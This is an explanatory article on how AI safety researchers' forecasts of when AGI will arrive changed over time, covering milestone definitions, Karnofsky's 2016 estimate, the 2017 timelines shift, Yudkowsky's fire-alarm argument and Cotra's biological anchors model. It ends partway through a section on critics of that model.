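# How the AI safety community's expectations about AGI timing changed, and who changed them

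## What exactly is being predicted when people argue about AGI timelines?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. People who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, have publicly debated when AGI will arrive since about 2014. Many of them once expected it around the middle of the century and now expect it around 2030, though estimates sometimes moved later in between. The date matters to them because it determines how much time there is to learn to control such systems.

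A "timeline" in these arguments is a person's belief about when AI will reach some milestone, and people often don't say which milestone they mean. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. It attributes much of the apparent disagreement to differing definitions, but also finds that substantial disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definition.

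### The rival milestones

Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, quotes OpenAI's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves open whether physical work counts, and whether "most" is measured by the hours people spend on tasks or the wages they earn. Two people could therefore disagree in good faith about whether the same system qualifies. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) abandons "AGI" as a precise term and keeps it only as a loose label for a set of narrower milestones.

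Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, to mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often define this with a measurable threshold, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was about transformative AI, although later writers often quote it as a date for AGI.

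The term "high-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts, a group that has run several of them, defines it as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That includes plumbing and surgery, so the definition is much more demanding than OpenAI's. (An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same term for machines that could carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is much easier.) AI Impacts also asked about "full automation of labor", when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the 2023 survey, the medians were 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation. The wording of both definitions covers only what machines could do, although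 Sarma and colleagues explain full automation as requiring deployment across the economy. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to the question.

Other forecasters leave out the physical world. In *AI Timelines*, a written debate from November 2023, Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed at the time. Their median answers were 4, 13 and 40 years, so they disagreed widely even with a shared definition. He also asked when humanity would use a thousand times as much energy as it did then. He guessed that most people expect both events to come later than whatever they have in mind when asked for their timelines.

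Automated Coder is narrower still. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's later milestone, "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), is AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the group uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI in its recent charts. To make TED-AI checkable, the group specifies a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

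The share of code that AI writes is different from all of these. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the code the company merged as of November 2026, while people still set the higher-level directions. That figure is not enough to answer even the Automated Coder question, which depends on how well the company would manage with only its engineers or only its AI.

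Two forecasters could foresee the same events exactly and still give AGI dates of 2028 and 2040 if they had different milestones in mind. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in 2028 a company finishes a system that plans, writes and repairs software so well that the company would rather lose its engineers than the system. The system meets the Automated Coder milestone, but it does not retain what a client told it last month and misjudges which experiments are worth running, so it cannot take over most office jobs. By 2031, upgrades have fixed these problems and it can do 99% of remote work. It now passes Habryka's test, and anyone who counts only desk work would call it AGI. It still cannot rewire a house or turn a patient in bed more cheaply than a human worker, so high-level machine intelligence does not arrive until robots improve, perhaps in 2040. Transformative AI might come earlier,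 if the system's research sets off an industrial boom in 2035, or later, if licensing boards and a shortage of electricity delay the boom.

Adoption can add a further delay. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters everyday use, and when it has measurable effects on society. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, so AI may not face the same lag. Forecasts also depend on political assumptions. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

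Who has the shorter timeline can depend on the milestone. A forecaster commenting on the LessWrong copy of the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected Automated Coder sooner than Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project did, but expected TED-AI later. Charts that put many people's forecasts on one axis therefore have to fit some of them to a milestone they don't quite match. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), FutureSearch plots 15 sets of forecasts against a single definition, the automation of most purely cognitive labor, and acknowledges that for some of the researchers this is "a bit of a stretch".

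### Median, mode and the tails

A timeline is a probability distribution in which a person spreads 100% of their belief over the possible dates, including "never". Few serious forecasters put all of it on one year. For example, someone might hold the following view of AGI.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
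| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| Later or never | 47% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027 (as long as no later year has more than a 20% chance). The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030. A newspaper could print "Expert expects AGI in 2027" or "Expert expects AGI in 2030" about the same forecast. It could also report a three-year delay by quoting the mode one year and the median the next. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes press coverage of the group's best-known scenario for roughly this mistake. Forecasters don't always distinguish strictly between the two either. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario showed what its writers thought most likely, but that it was debatable whether this meant the median or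 the mode.

For someone planning against disaster, early dates with a low probability may matter more than the median date. If the probability for 2027 is spread evenly over the year, the person in the table gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the middle of 2027. Anyone who shares that view and wants a 90% chance of having safeguards ready before AGI arrives has to finish them by then, three years before the median.

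A forecast's late tail can be very long. At the end of 2025, Lifland put the chance of Automated Coder at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. Ranges this wide are understandable because one uncertain assumption can move a forecast by decades. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives an example from the AI Futures Model, where changing the assumption about whether AI's progress on long tasks is faster than exponential could shift Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

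A median can also move later when the only thing a person has learned is that another year has passed without AGI. Suppose 2027 ends and AGI has not come. The person in the table removes that year's 20% and divides the remaining probabilities by 0.8. That gives about 19% for 2028, 12.5% for 2029 and 10% for 2030. These add up to only 41%, so the median is now after 2030.

The wording of the question also affects the distribution people give. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability of a milestone by a fixed year, and others for the year at which the probability would reach a fixed level. Both forms should give the same distribution, but the answers differed widely in the 2023 survey. The AI Futures Project takes this as a sign that most experts have not thought much about forecasting AGI.

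### Timelines and takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond any person, and its speed is a separate question from when it starts. Two people might both expect AGI in 2030, while one expects superintelligence in 2031 and the other in 2045. The world would have one year to notice and correct mistakes in the first case and fifteen in the second. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for a fast takeoff and Paul Christiano for a slow one, and neither position implies a date for AGI. The AI Futures Project considers takeoff "at least as important to forecast" as timelines, and notes that it gets far less attention.

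The timing of AGI and the speed of takeoff are related, since AI that speeds up AI research could both bring AGI sooner and shorten the takeoff that follows. In the AI Futures Model, runs with short timelines also tend to have fast takeoffs. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's makers, was not sure that this is right. He reasoned that if AGI comes late, vast amounts of computing power will have accumulated by then, and takeoff could be extremely fast. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive less than a year after Automated Coder, and a 60% chance that it would arrive less than three years after.

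### The institutions

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name, has long warned that superhuman AI could cause human extinction. The Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until the university closed it in 2024, studied the largest risks to humanity's future, including AI. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder of AI safety work in this period and employed several of the forecasters. Much of the argument took place on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started in 2009, and on the Effective Altruism Forum, a similar site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

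Epoch AI is a research institute that collects data on the computation, cost and performance of AI systems. Its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same test scores and still disagree about high-level machine intelligence, because they disagree about how much the tests measure. METR, which evaluates the most advanced AI models, is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task a system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and now revises its forecasts every few months. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteer forecasters, has to specify exactly what would count as AGI, and Sarma and colleagues judge its criteria easier to meet than many common definitions.

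### The evidence

Forecasters mostly draw on four kinds of evidence:

- Computation: how much arithmetic it would take to train AGI, often by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford that much.
- Trends in capability: how fast a measured ability such as METR's time horizon is growing, and when the line reaches the level that a milestone seems to need.
- Expert opinion: what informed people say when someone asks them, as in AI Impacts' surveys or the panel of experts and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records) in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
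- Base rates from history: how often ambitious research efforts have succeeded per year of trying, or how sharply economic growth has sped up before, with the details of present AI systems mostly set aside.

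## What did AI safety researchers expect between 2014 and 2019?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced many people to the case for worrying about advanced AI, but it gives no date for its arrival. Bostrom thought it somewhat likely that machines would reach human-level intelligence this century. He said his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being close or precisely predictable. He was writing about what would follow once an intellect far exceeded people in nearly every field, and somebody would have to solve that problem whenever it arose.

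Few people were working on AI safety. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. There was little information about when AGI might arrive beyond surveys of AI researchers.

### Karnofsky's 10%

In May 2016, as Open Philanthropy prepared to make AI risk a major priority, Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within the next 20 years (*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would still give at least 10%, and highly confident that it would give at least 1%. He wrote in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) that his view of the importance of AI risk had shifted "fairly dramatically" over several years.

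He made the comparison with the Industrial Revolution concrete by listing three developments that would count. The first was AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing some world-changing technology. The second was AI that could do the tasks in most full-time jobs of 2016, or in jobs paying more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. The third was a change of that size caused directly by surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other AI-based technology.

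Surveys and trends contributed little to the estimate. Karnofsky doubted that survey respondents had broken the question into parts before answering. The best-known trend was the falling price of computing power. It suggested that affordable computers might already match the processing power of a human brain, but he thought this had very limited relevance to forecasting what AI would be able to do.

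Karnofsky put more weight on whether a few general methods could handle most intellectual work. If so, progress could come in many fields at once. Otherwise, AI would have to master one job at a time, and transformative AI would probably be far away. He thought the evidence was compatible with either, though deep learning (training large networks of simple units on data) had recently made general methods look more plausible. In the ImageNet competition, where programs label photographs, the best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained person. Related methods improved speech recognition, and one system learned to play many Atari games about as well as people do, without special tuning for each game. He thought there was a real possibility that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more advances of similar scope, would be enough to handle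 most intellectual work.

Karnofsky based the 10% largely on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. (Amodei and Olah later co-founded Anthropic.) With three other early-career researchers, the advisers were drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not yet. It was not clear that the list was long. Many of the problems looked as if they might share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error or more study of the brain. Karnofsky's example of a problem that might prove very hard, and slow everything down, was unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data. (Language models later got most of their knowledge in roughly this way, by predicting the next piece of ordinary text.) Taken together, the group's opinions implied a 10% or greater chance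 within 20 years, the figure Karnofsky adopted.

Karnofsky acknowledged that he was relying on a few people he knew, and that there were "risks in leaning too heavily on their thinking". His three advisers were close friends, relatively junior and not a representative sample. He had also tested his conclusions on a good number of other researchers, in confidence and often in a hurry, and saw few signs that they found the conclusions unreasonable. But he did not publish the list of researchers or any individual's estimate, so outsiders could not check the most important step in his argument. He said he did not expect the post to convince them.

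The number was a considered estimate, though. He could say what would have lowered it, such as a longer and more varied list of open problems. He gave a chance of 5% or less to meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years, although that might look about as likely at first glance. He also considered the objection that AI researchers had raised false hopes before. He found at least one such period, before the mid-1970s, but thought researchers' forecasts since then had been fairly cautious.

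The 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years is compatible with very different median dates, so it was not a prediction that transformative AI was far away. Someone whose median is 2040 can agree with it, and so can someone who thinks transformative AI has the same small chance of arriving every year. For the second person, that chance is about 0.5% a year and the median falls in the late 2140s.

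Yudkowsky later attacked statements of this kind. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he compared them to an expert in an expensive suit announcing a 10% chance that a ship could sink as early as next week, when it has already hit an iceberg and someone is shouting for the passengers to get to the lifeboats. A former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Open Philanthropy funded, took nearly the opposite view in a comment on the LessWrong copy of the post. He wrote that almost everyone between 2016 and 2020 believed AGI was a long way off, and that Open Philanthropy looked at some thin arguments, saw a real chance of AGI within two decades and put a lot of effort into that possibility. His account seems fairer to the 2016 statement than Yudkowsky's comparison, because Karnofsky presented his 10% as a reason to make AI a priority and said he would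 have ranked the cause lower without it.

### The timelines scare of 2017

On April 30, 2017, MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* that its senior staff now thought shorter timelines more likely than they had before. The staff cited the money and talent flowing into AI and the leading companies that openly named AGI as their goal. They also cited AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, which had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five in March 2016.

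AlphaGo worried AI safety researchers because they thought it contained no great new idea. Known techniques and a lot of computing power had taken a program from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within months. If Go needed no conceptual breakthrough, other difficult skills might need fewer breakthroughs than MIRI had assumed.

MIRI's staff disagreed with one another, but on average they thought AGI was moderately more likely to arrive before 2035 than they had a year or two earlier. Collectively, they still gave a medium-to-high probability to AGI not existing by then. They had already been preparing for an early arrival. A comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* says MIRI's machine learning research agenda was based on the possibility that there would not be much time.

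William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, referred to "the Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in a December 2025 comment on Yudkowsky's post. When another reader asked what that was, MacAskill replied that, as he remembered it, the scare began mainly when "a couple of leading AI safety ML researchers", whom he did not name, started arguing that AGI was about five years away. He wrote that AlphaGo had also frightened people, as had its successor AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. He added that many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, then expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

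DeepMind announced AlphaZero in December 2017, months after MIRI's update, so it can only have added to a change that had already started. MacAskill thinks the unnamed researchers were right on the main point, that much larger versions of existing kinds of system would be much more capable, but wrong about the date. Five years from 2017 was 2022, and although ChatGPT came out that November, few people would call it AGI.

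There is better evidence for what some people at Oxford believed. Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, replied in the same thread that he had run an exercise in 2017 with many of the institute's well-known staff, though not Bostrom. Each person drew a curve showing the probability that AGI would have arrived by each year. Ord still had the charts and read off the eight medians: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

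The median of these dates is 2034, then 17 years away, and it stays the same if any one person is left out. The average is about 2041 because the two latest dates raise it. Five of the eight dates are within three years of one another, while the full range covers 55 years. The participants did not see each other's curves during the exercise, but they were colleagues and had presumably discussed the subject before, so the cluster around 2034 is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be.

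Ord made his figures public eight years after the exercise, without the other participants' names, the full curves or the definition of AGI they had used. The figures are still more reliable than memory. A day before Ord shared them, MacAskill recalled Ord's median as 15 years, but it was 17 on the chart. That error is small, but there is no chart to check MacAskill's account of the five-year researchers against.

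Only the earliest of the eight Oxford dates has passed, and it was wrong. Both men think the dates have held up well, but it is too early to say so with much confidence. The other seven look less strange now than they would have to most people in 2017, but that only shows that opinion has moved towards them.

### The case against waiting for a signal

Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* in October 2017. He argued against people who wanted to delay safety work because they thought AGI was too far off for anyone to do anything useful yet. Their plan depends on some future event making it clear to everyone that it is time to start.

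The title refers to an experiment that Latané and Darley ran in 1968. They asked groups of three students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke, and five of the eight groups didn't react or report the smoke. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because people try to look calm while they check whether anyone else is worried, so they see only other people looking calm. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but it gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for doing so.

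He gave five reasons not to wait. One, which he took from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, was that doing nothing would be unjustified even if the other side was right that AGI was thirty years away. If astronomers spotted an alien ship that would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

Yudkowsky's remaining arguments were for distrusting the feeling that AGI is far off. People close to a breakthrough have badly misjudged how far away it was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky took such statements to mean "I don't see how to do this", a feeling that is the same whether the answer is two years away or fifty.

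Most experts also know less about their problem than Wright and Fermi knew about theirs. A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people in the world are ready to make it, and a typical researcher doesn't know what they know. When Fermi's reactor was running in a squash court at the University of Chicago, a physicist outside the project probably still thought nuclear energy was fifty years away.

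Researchers also misjudge difficulty because their tools keep improving. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years it took before a single graduate student with newer tools could do in a week anything the whole field had once been able to do with neural networks. The most common answer was five. He suspected that researchers who called AGI distant were estimating how long it would take them to build it with the tools they already had.

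His last and bluntest ground was that most talk of distant AGI had no model of progress behind it. He had once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had just agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. There was a silence, and then two tentative answers. One was a robot that empties a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. The best result at the time of the panel was between 50 and 60%, and within months a paper reported up to 70%. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who could rule out AGI for decades should have had easier predictions ready. (He also cited an earlier survey of AI researchers, with a gap between tasks and occupations much like the one in 2023.)

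Yudkowsky then made a stronger claim, that no sign short of AGI itself would settle whether AGI was near, because an impressive result can always mean that the task was easier than people thought. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers learned mostly that a machine can play superb chess without much general ability. Yudkowsky believed that AlphaGo was different because its methods looked fairly general, but he accepted that others could reasonably dispute this. Skeptical researchers had set their own conditions for alarm: seeing how to build AGI, finding their work easy, and being impressed by how intelligent their machines seemed. He thought these conditions would be met only when AGI was finished or very nearly finished. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quoted his conclusion that people must either act despite the uncertainty or act too late.

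Yudkowsky wrote that he did not claim to know that AGI was imminent, and that people can rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than a year or two ahead. His argument should barely shorten anyone's timeline, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and that experts would call it distant 90% of the time if it were near and 95% if it were far. When the experts do call it distant, the 20% falls only to 19%, so their opinion is almost no evidence either way.

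Someone who had been sure that AGI was far off because experts said so would have to become less sure and give earlier dates more probability. But the argument counts equally against the forecasts of researchers who expected AGI in five years. That year Yudkowsky also bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone before 2030, but nothing in the essay supports that date.

Yudkowsky's weakest premise is the historical one. People remember what Wright and Fermi said because the breakthroughs followed so soon. To learn how often experts miss a breakthrough that is close, Yudkowsky would also have had to count the experts who said "fifty years" and were right, which he did not attempt. His two cases show that calm among experts doesn't guarantee safety, which is all he needs to argue against waiting, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely the experts are to be wrong this time.

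Yudkowsky's claim about alarms has since been partly tested. In 2025, he wrote that ChatGPT had changed which opinions about AI lowered people's status, and that there was no longer a big social penalty for expecting AGI before 2055. By that account, ChatGPT did much of what he had said a fire alarm does, because it made such opinions safe to express. But as he had predicted, it did not bring agreement about how much time was left.

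### Private dates and public ones

The Oxford medians are earlier than anything the same circle committed to in public, though they don't contradict its public statements. Someone with a median of 2034 could easily agree with Karnofsky's "at least 10%" by 2036, and could just about accept MIRI's "medium-to-high" chance of no AGI by 2035. But readers in 2017 could not have learned from those statements that a typical participant in Ord's exercise saw an even chance of AGI by 2034.

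The public forecasts that followed gave later dates. In LessWrong's *Forecasting Thread AI Timelines* (2020), the combined median in September 2020 was June 2047, about 13 years after the Oxford figure. Discretion does not explain all of that difference. Different people were answering three years later, possibly about different milestones. The LessWrong figure also blends whole distributions, weighted by readers' votes, so every forecaster's late tail can make it later, whereas Ord took the median of eight medians.

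Some people had reasons to be careful about what they said. In Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky warned that drawing attention to AI risk could lead to inaccurate media coverage, and then to premature or counterproductive regulation. In 2017, MIRI decided to keep some of its new research private, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer. Some people who expected AGI soon asked their listeners not to share that view.

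Yudkowsky's less flattering explanation is that short timelines earned people contempt before ChatGPT, and that Open Philanthropy drifted towards whatever opinions would win approval from the people it cared about. The Oxford charts fit only part of this. They show that people privately expected AGI at early dates that they did not publish, as one would expect if stating them publicly drew contempt. But this also means that their private beliefs had not drifted towards the more respectable later dates.

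Nobody in the thread produced comparable charts for Open Philanthropy, and people's recollections differ. MacAskill had the impression that people around the organisation generally expected AGI sooner than Cotra forecast in her 2020 report. The former researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, who was defending the organisation, agreed that if it had to be assigned a single view, its median estimate by about 2020 put AGI roughly 30 years away.

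In 2017, MIRI listed the Future of Humanity Institute among the groups it most wanted to compare its picture of the future with. Yet in December 2025, MIRI's co-founder Yudkowsky still believed that effective altruists at Oxford had shared the 30-year view, until Ord looked up the charts.

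## How did Ajeya Cotra derive a date from the computation of the brain, and where did it go wrong?

Neither Karnofsky's 10% nor the Oxford charts came with a calculation that an outsider could check. Open Philanthropy asked Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, to attempt one. As Scott Alexander explains in his review *Biological Anchors* (2022), the funder had about $20 billion and cared a great deal about getting such questions right. (Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and later helped to write *AI 2027*.)

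According to *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), Cotra did most of the work between May 2019 and July 2020. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 shortly before she started and the much larger GPT-3 shortly before she finished. The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei, one of Karnofsky's advisers in 2016, and Paul Christiano, though the conclusions were hers. She posted the result on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*, warning that it might contain errors and asking people not to share its charts on social media without the reasoning behind them.

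The brain is the only working example of general intelligence, so Cotra used it to help estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Her forecast is the date by which she estimated somebody would be able and willing to pay for that much.

### The computation a transformative model would need

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) began by asking how much arithmetic it would have taken to train a transformative model in 2020, using that year's algorithms and a few years of effort. She measured this in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. For scale, the largest training run of 2019 took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. It produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft.

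She put the brain's processing at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that a model would need ten times as much, since human designs tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts. A neural network of that size would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The training total is then a product of three quantities:

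training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per data point × number of data points

The number of data points grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, in proportion to the parameter count raised to the power of 0.8. The seconds per data point are the "effective horizon length", roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether one version of a model is better than a slightly different one. This is almost instant for a model that predicts the next word, but could take months for one that is learning to run a company.

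Cotra worked through a small case, a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would have to be larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with about 3 billion parameters, and run at about 10¹¹ FLOP per second. Her scaling rule gives about 65 billion data points for that many parameters. If each data point takes an hour of play, training would require about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. That would explain why nobody had built one, because a machine that learns games quickly isn't worth that much.

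The horizon length was her largest uncertainty. She found every value from one second to several years plausible, and making the horizon ten times longer multiplies the total training computation by ten. The case for a long horizon is based on how fast people learn. GPT-3 trained on about 3,000 years' worth of human reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among animals whose generations lasted months or years, so training might also have to test each candidate model for that long.

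Cotra also had reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human supervisors can reward a step now if they know it will help later, as parents do with homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together, and skills learned on short problems might carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota had a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical game lasts about twenty. It still beat strong players because its excellent fighting made up for mediocre strategy. Several researchers told Cotra that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training. She remained very uncertain, and she thought differing intuitions about the horizon explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she had talked to.

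### Six anchors and their weights

Cotra split the neural-network estimate into three, by horizon length, and added three estimates based on other biological quantities. The medians below are for 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training costs about 1,000 times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
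| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, 9 hours to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training costs what all animal brains computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | | 10% |

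The lifetime anchor starts from a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models already needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with knowledge that a model would have to acquire. A good part of the resulting distribution still covered amounts of computation that companies could already afford. She reasoned that somebody would already have built a transformative model if it were that cheap, so she cut most of the low end, which moved the median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

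She estimated evolution's computation by assuming that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, at 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She expected that researchers could improve on natural selection, because it used needlessly large populations and a very noisy test of fitness, but she left the estimate high to allow for work she had not counted.

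The genome anchor is based on the fact that evolution searched among compact genomes, about 750 megabytes each for humans, rather than whole brains. Cotra argued against this anchor too. She pointed out that a mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so if the anchor were right, her game-learning model would have cost only a few million dollars, and somebody should have built one.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She treated the long-horizon anchor as the naive default and gave an 80% chance that it, or something cheaper, would be enough. She thought the medium-horizon anchor likeliest because the shortcuts she had listed could plausibly shorten the horizon by a factor of several hundred. The weights are symmetrical around it, with 35% on cheaper anchors and 35% on more expensive possibilities, so the middle of the combined distribution falls close to 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. (Later summaries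 don't always match these figures. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, for instance, counts five anchors and puts evolution at 10⁴⁵.)

### When somebody could afford it

From AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP to the medium-horizon anchor is a gap of 11.5 orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Cotra expected three trends to close it:

- Hardware prices: the cost of a FLOP halves every 2.5 years. A dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and can never buy more than 10²⁴.
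- Spending: the most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Its cost then doubles about every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows by 3% a year.
- Algorithms: the computation needed for a transformative model halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. The total saving by 2100 is at most 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, 1,000-fold for the medium-horizon and genome anchors, and 100,000-fold for evolution.

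Using only the central figures, the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor goes roughly like this:

| Year | Cost of largest run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP affordable | FLOP needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10²⁹ | 2 × 10³² |
| 2045 | $256 billion | 10²⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

The amount of computation someone could afford reaches the required amount in about 2045. Cotra made this comparison across her whole distribution of requirements, including the anchors that call for more computation than anyone could afford until much later. For the 10% chance that even the evolution anchor is too low, she assumed no transformative AI before 2100. In 2020, her median estimate was about 2050, with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

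Spending grows more slowly over time in Cotra's forecast, so any single annual growth rate is an average over some period. Spending multiplies by about 1,000 in the six years between AlphaStar and 2025, then grows by about a third each year, and eventually grows no faster than the economy. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?*, a reader's attempt to reconstruct her reasoning, has spending double every two years until 2040 and slow down afterwards.

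Cotra published a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess of 2050, so quoting only that date leaves out most of what she said about her uncertainty. According to *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2% in the conservative version and 45% in the aggressive one, and the conservative median is 2090.

### What the critics said at the time

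Yudkowsky attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He grouped Cotra's report with earlier forecasts that had failed. One was by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared computers with the brain in 1988 and predicted human-level AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky objected that a machine can match an ability of the brain while using resources in a completely different way. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He saw no better reason to think that we can infer an AI's FLOP from the brain's.

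He also rejected the idea that algorithms improve by a steady percentage each year. He thought a new way of building AI would probably make the calculation irrelevant. He compared this to aviation, where no amount of extra effort with the methods of 1900 would have produced the aeroplanes of 1920. Alexander wrote in his 2022 review that Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that unknown methods could come late as easily as early, but concluded that they would more likely speed things up. If the existing approach would succeed only in the 2050s, many talented people had three decades to find a better one.

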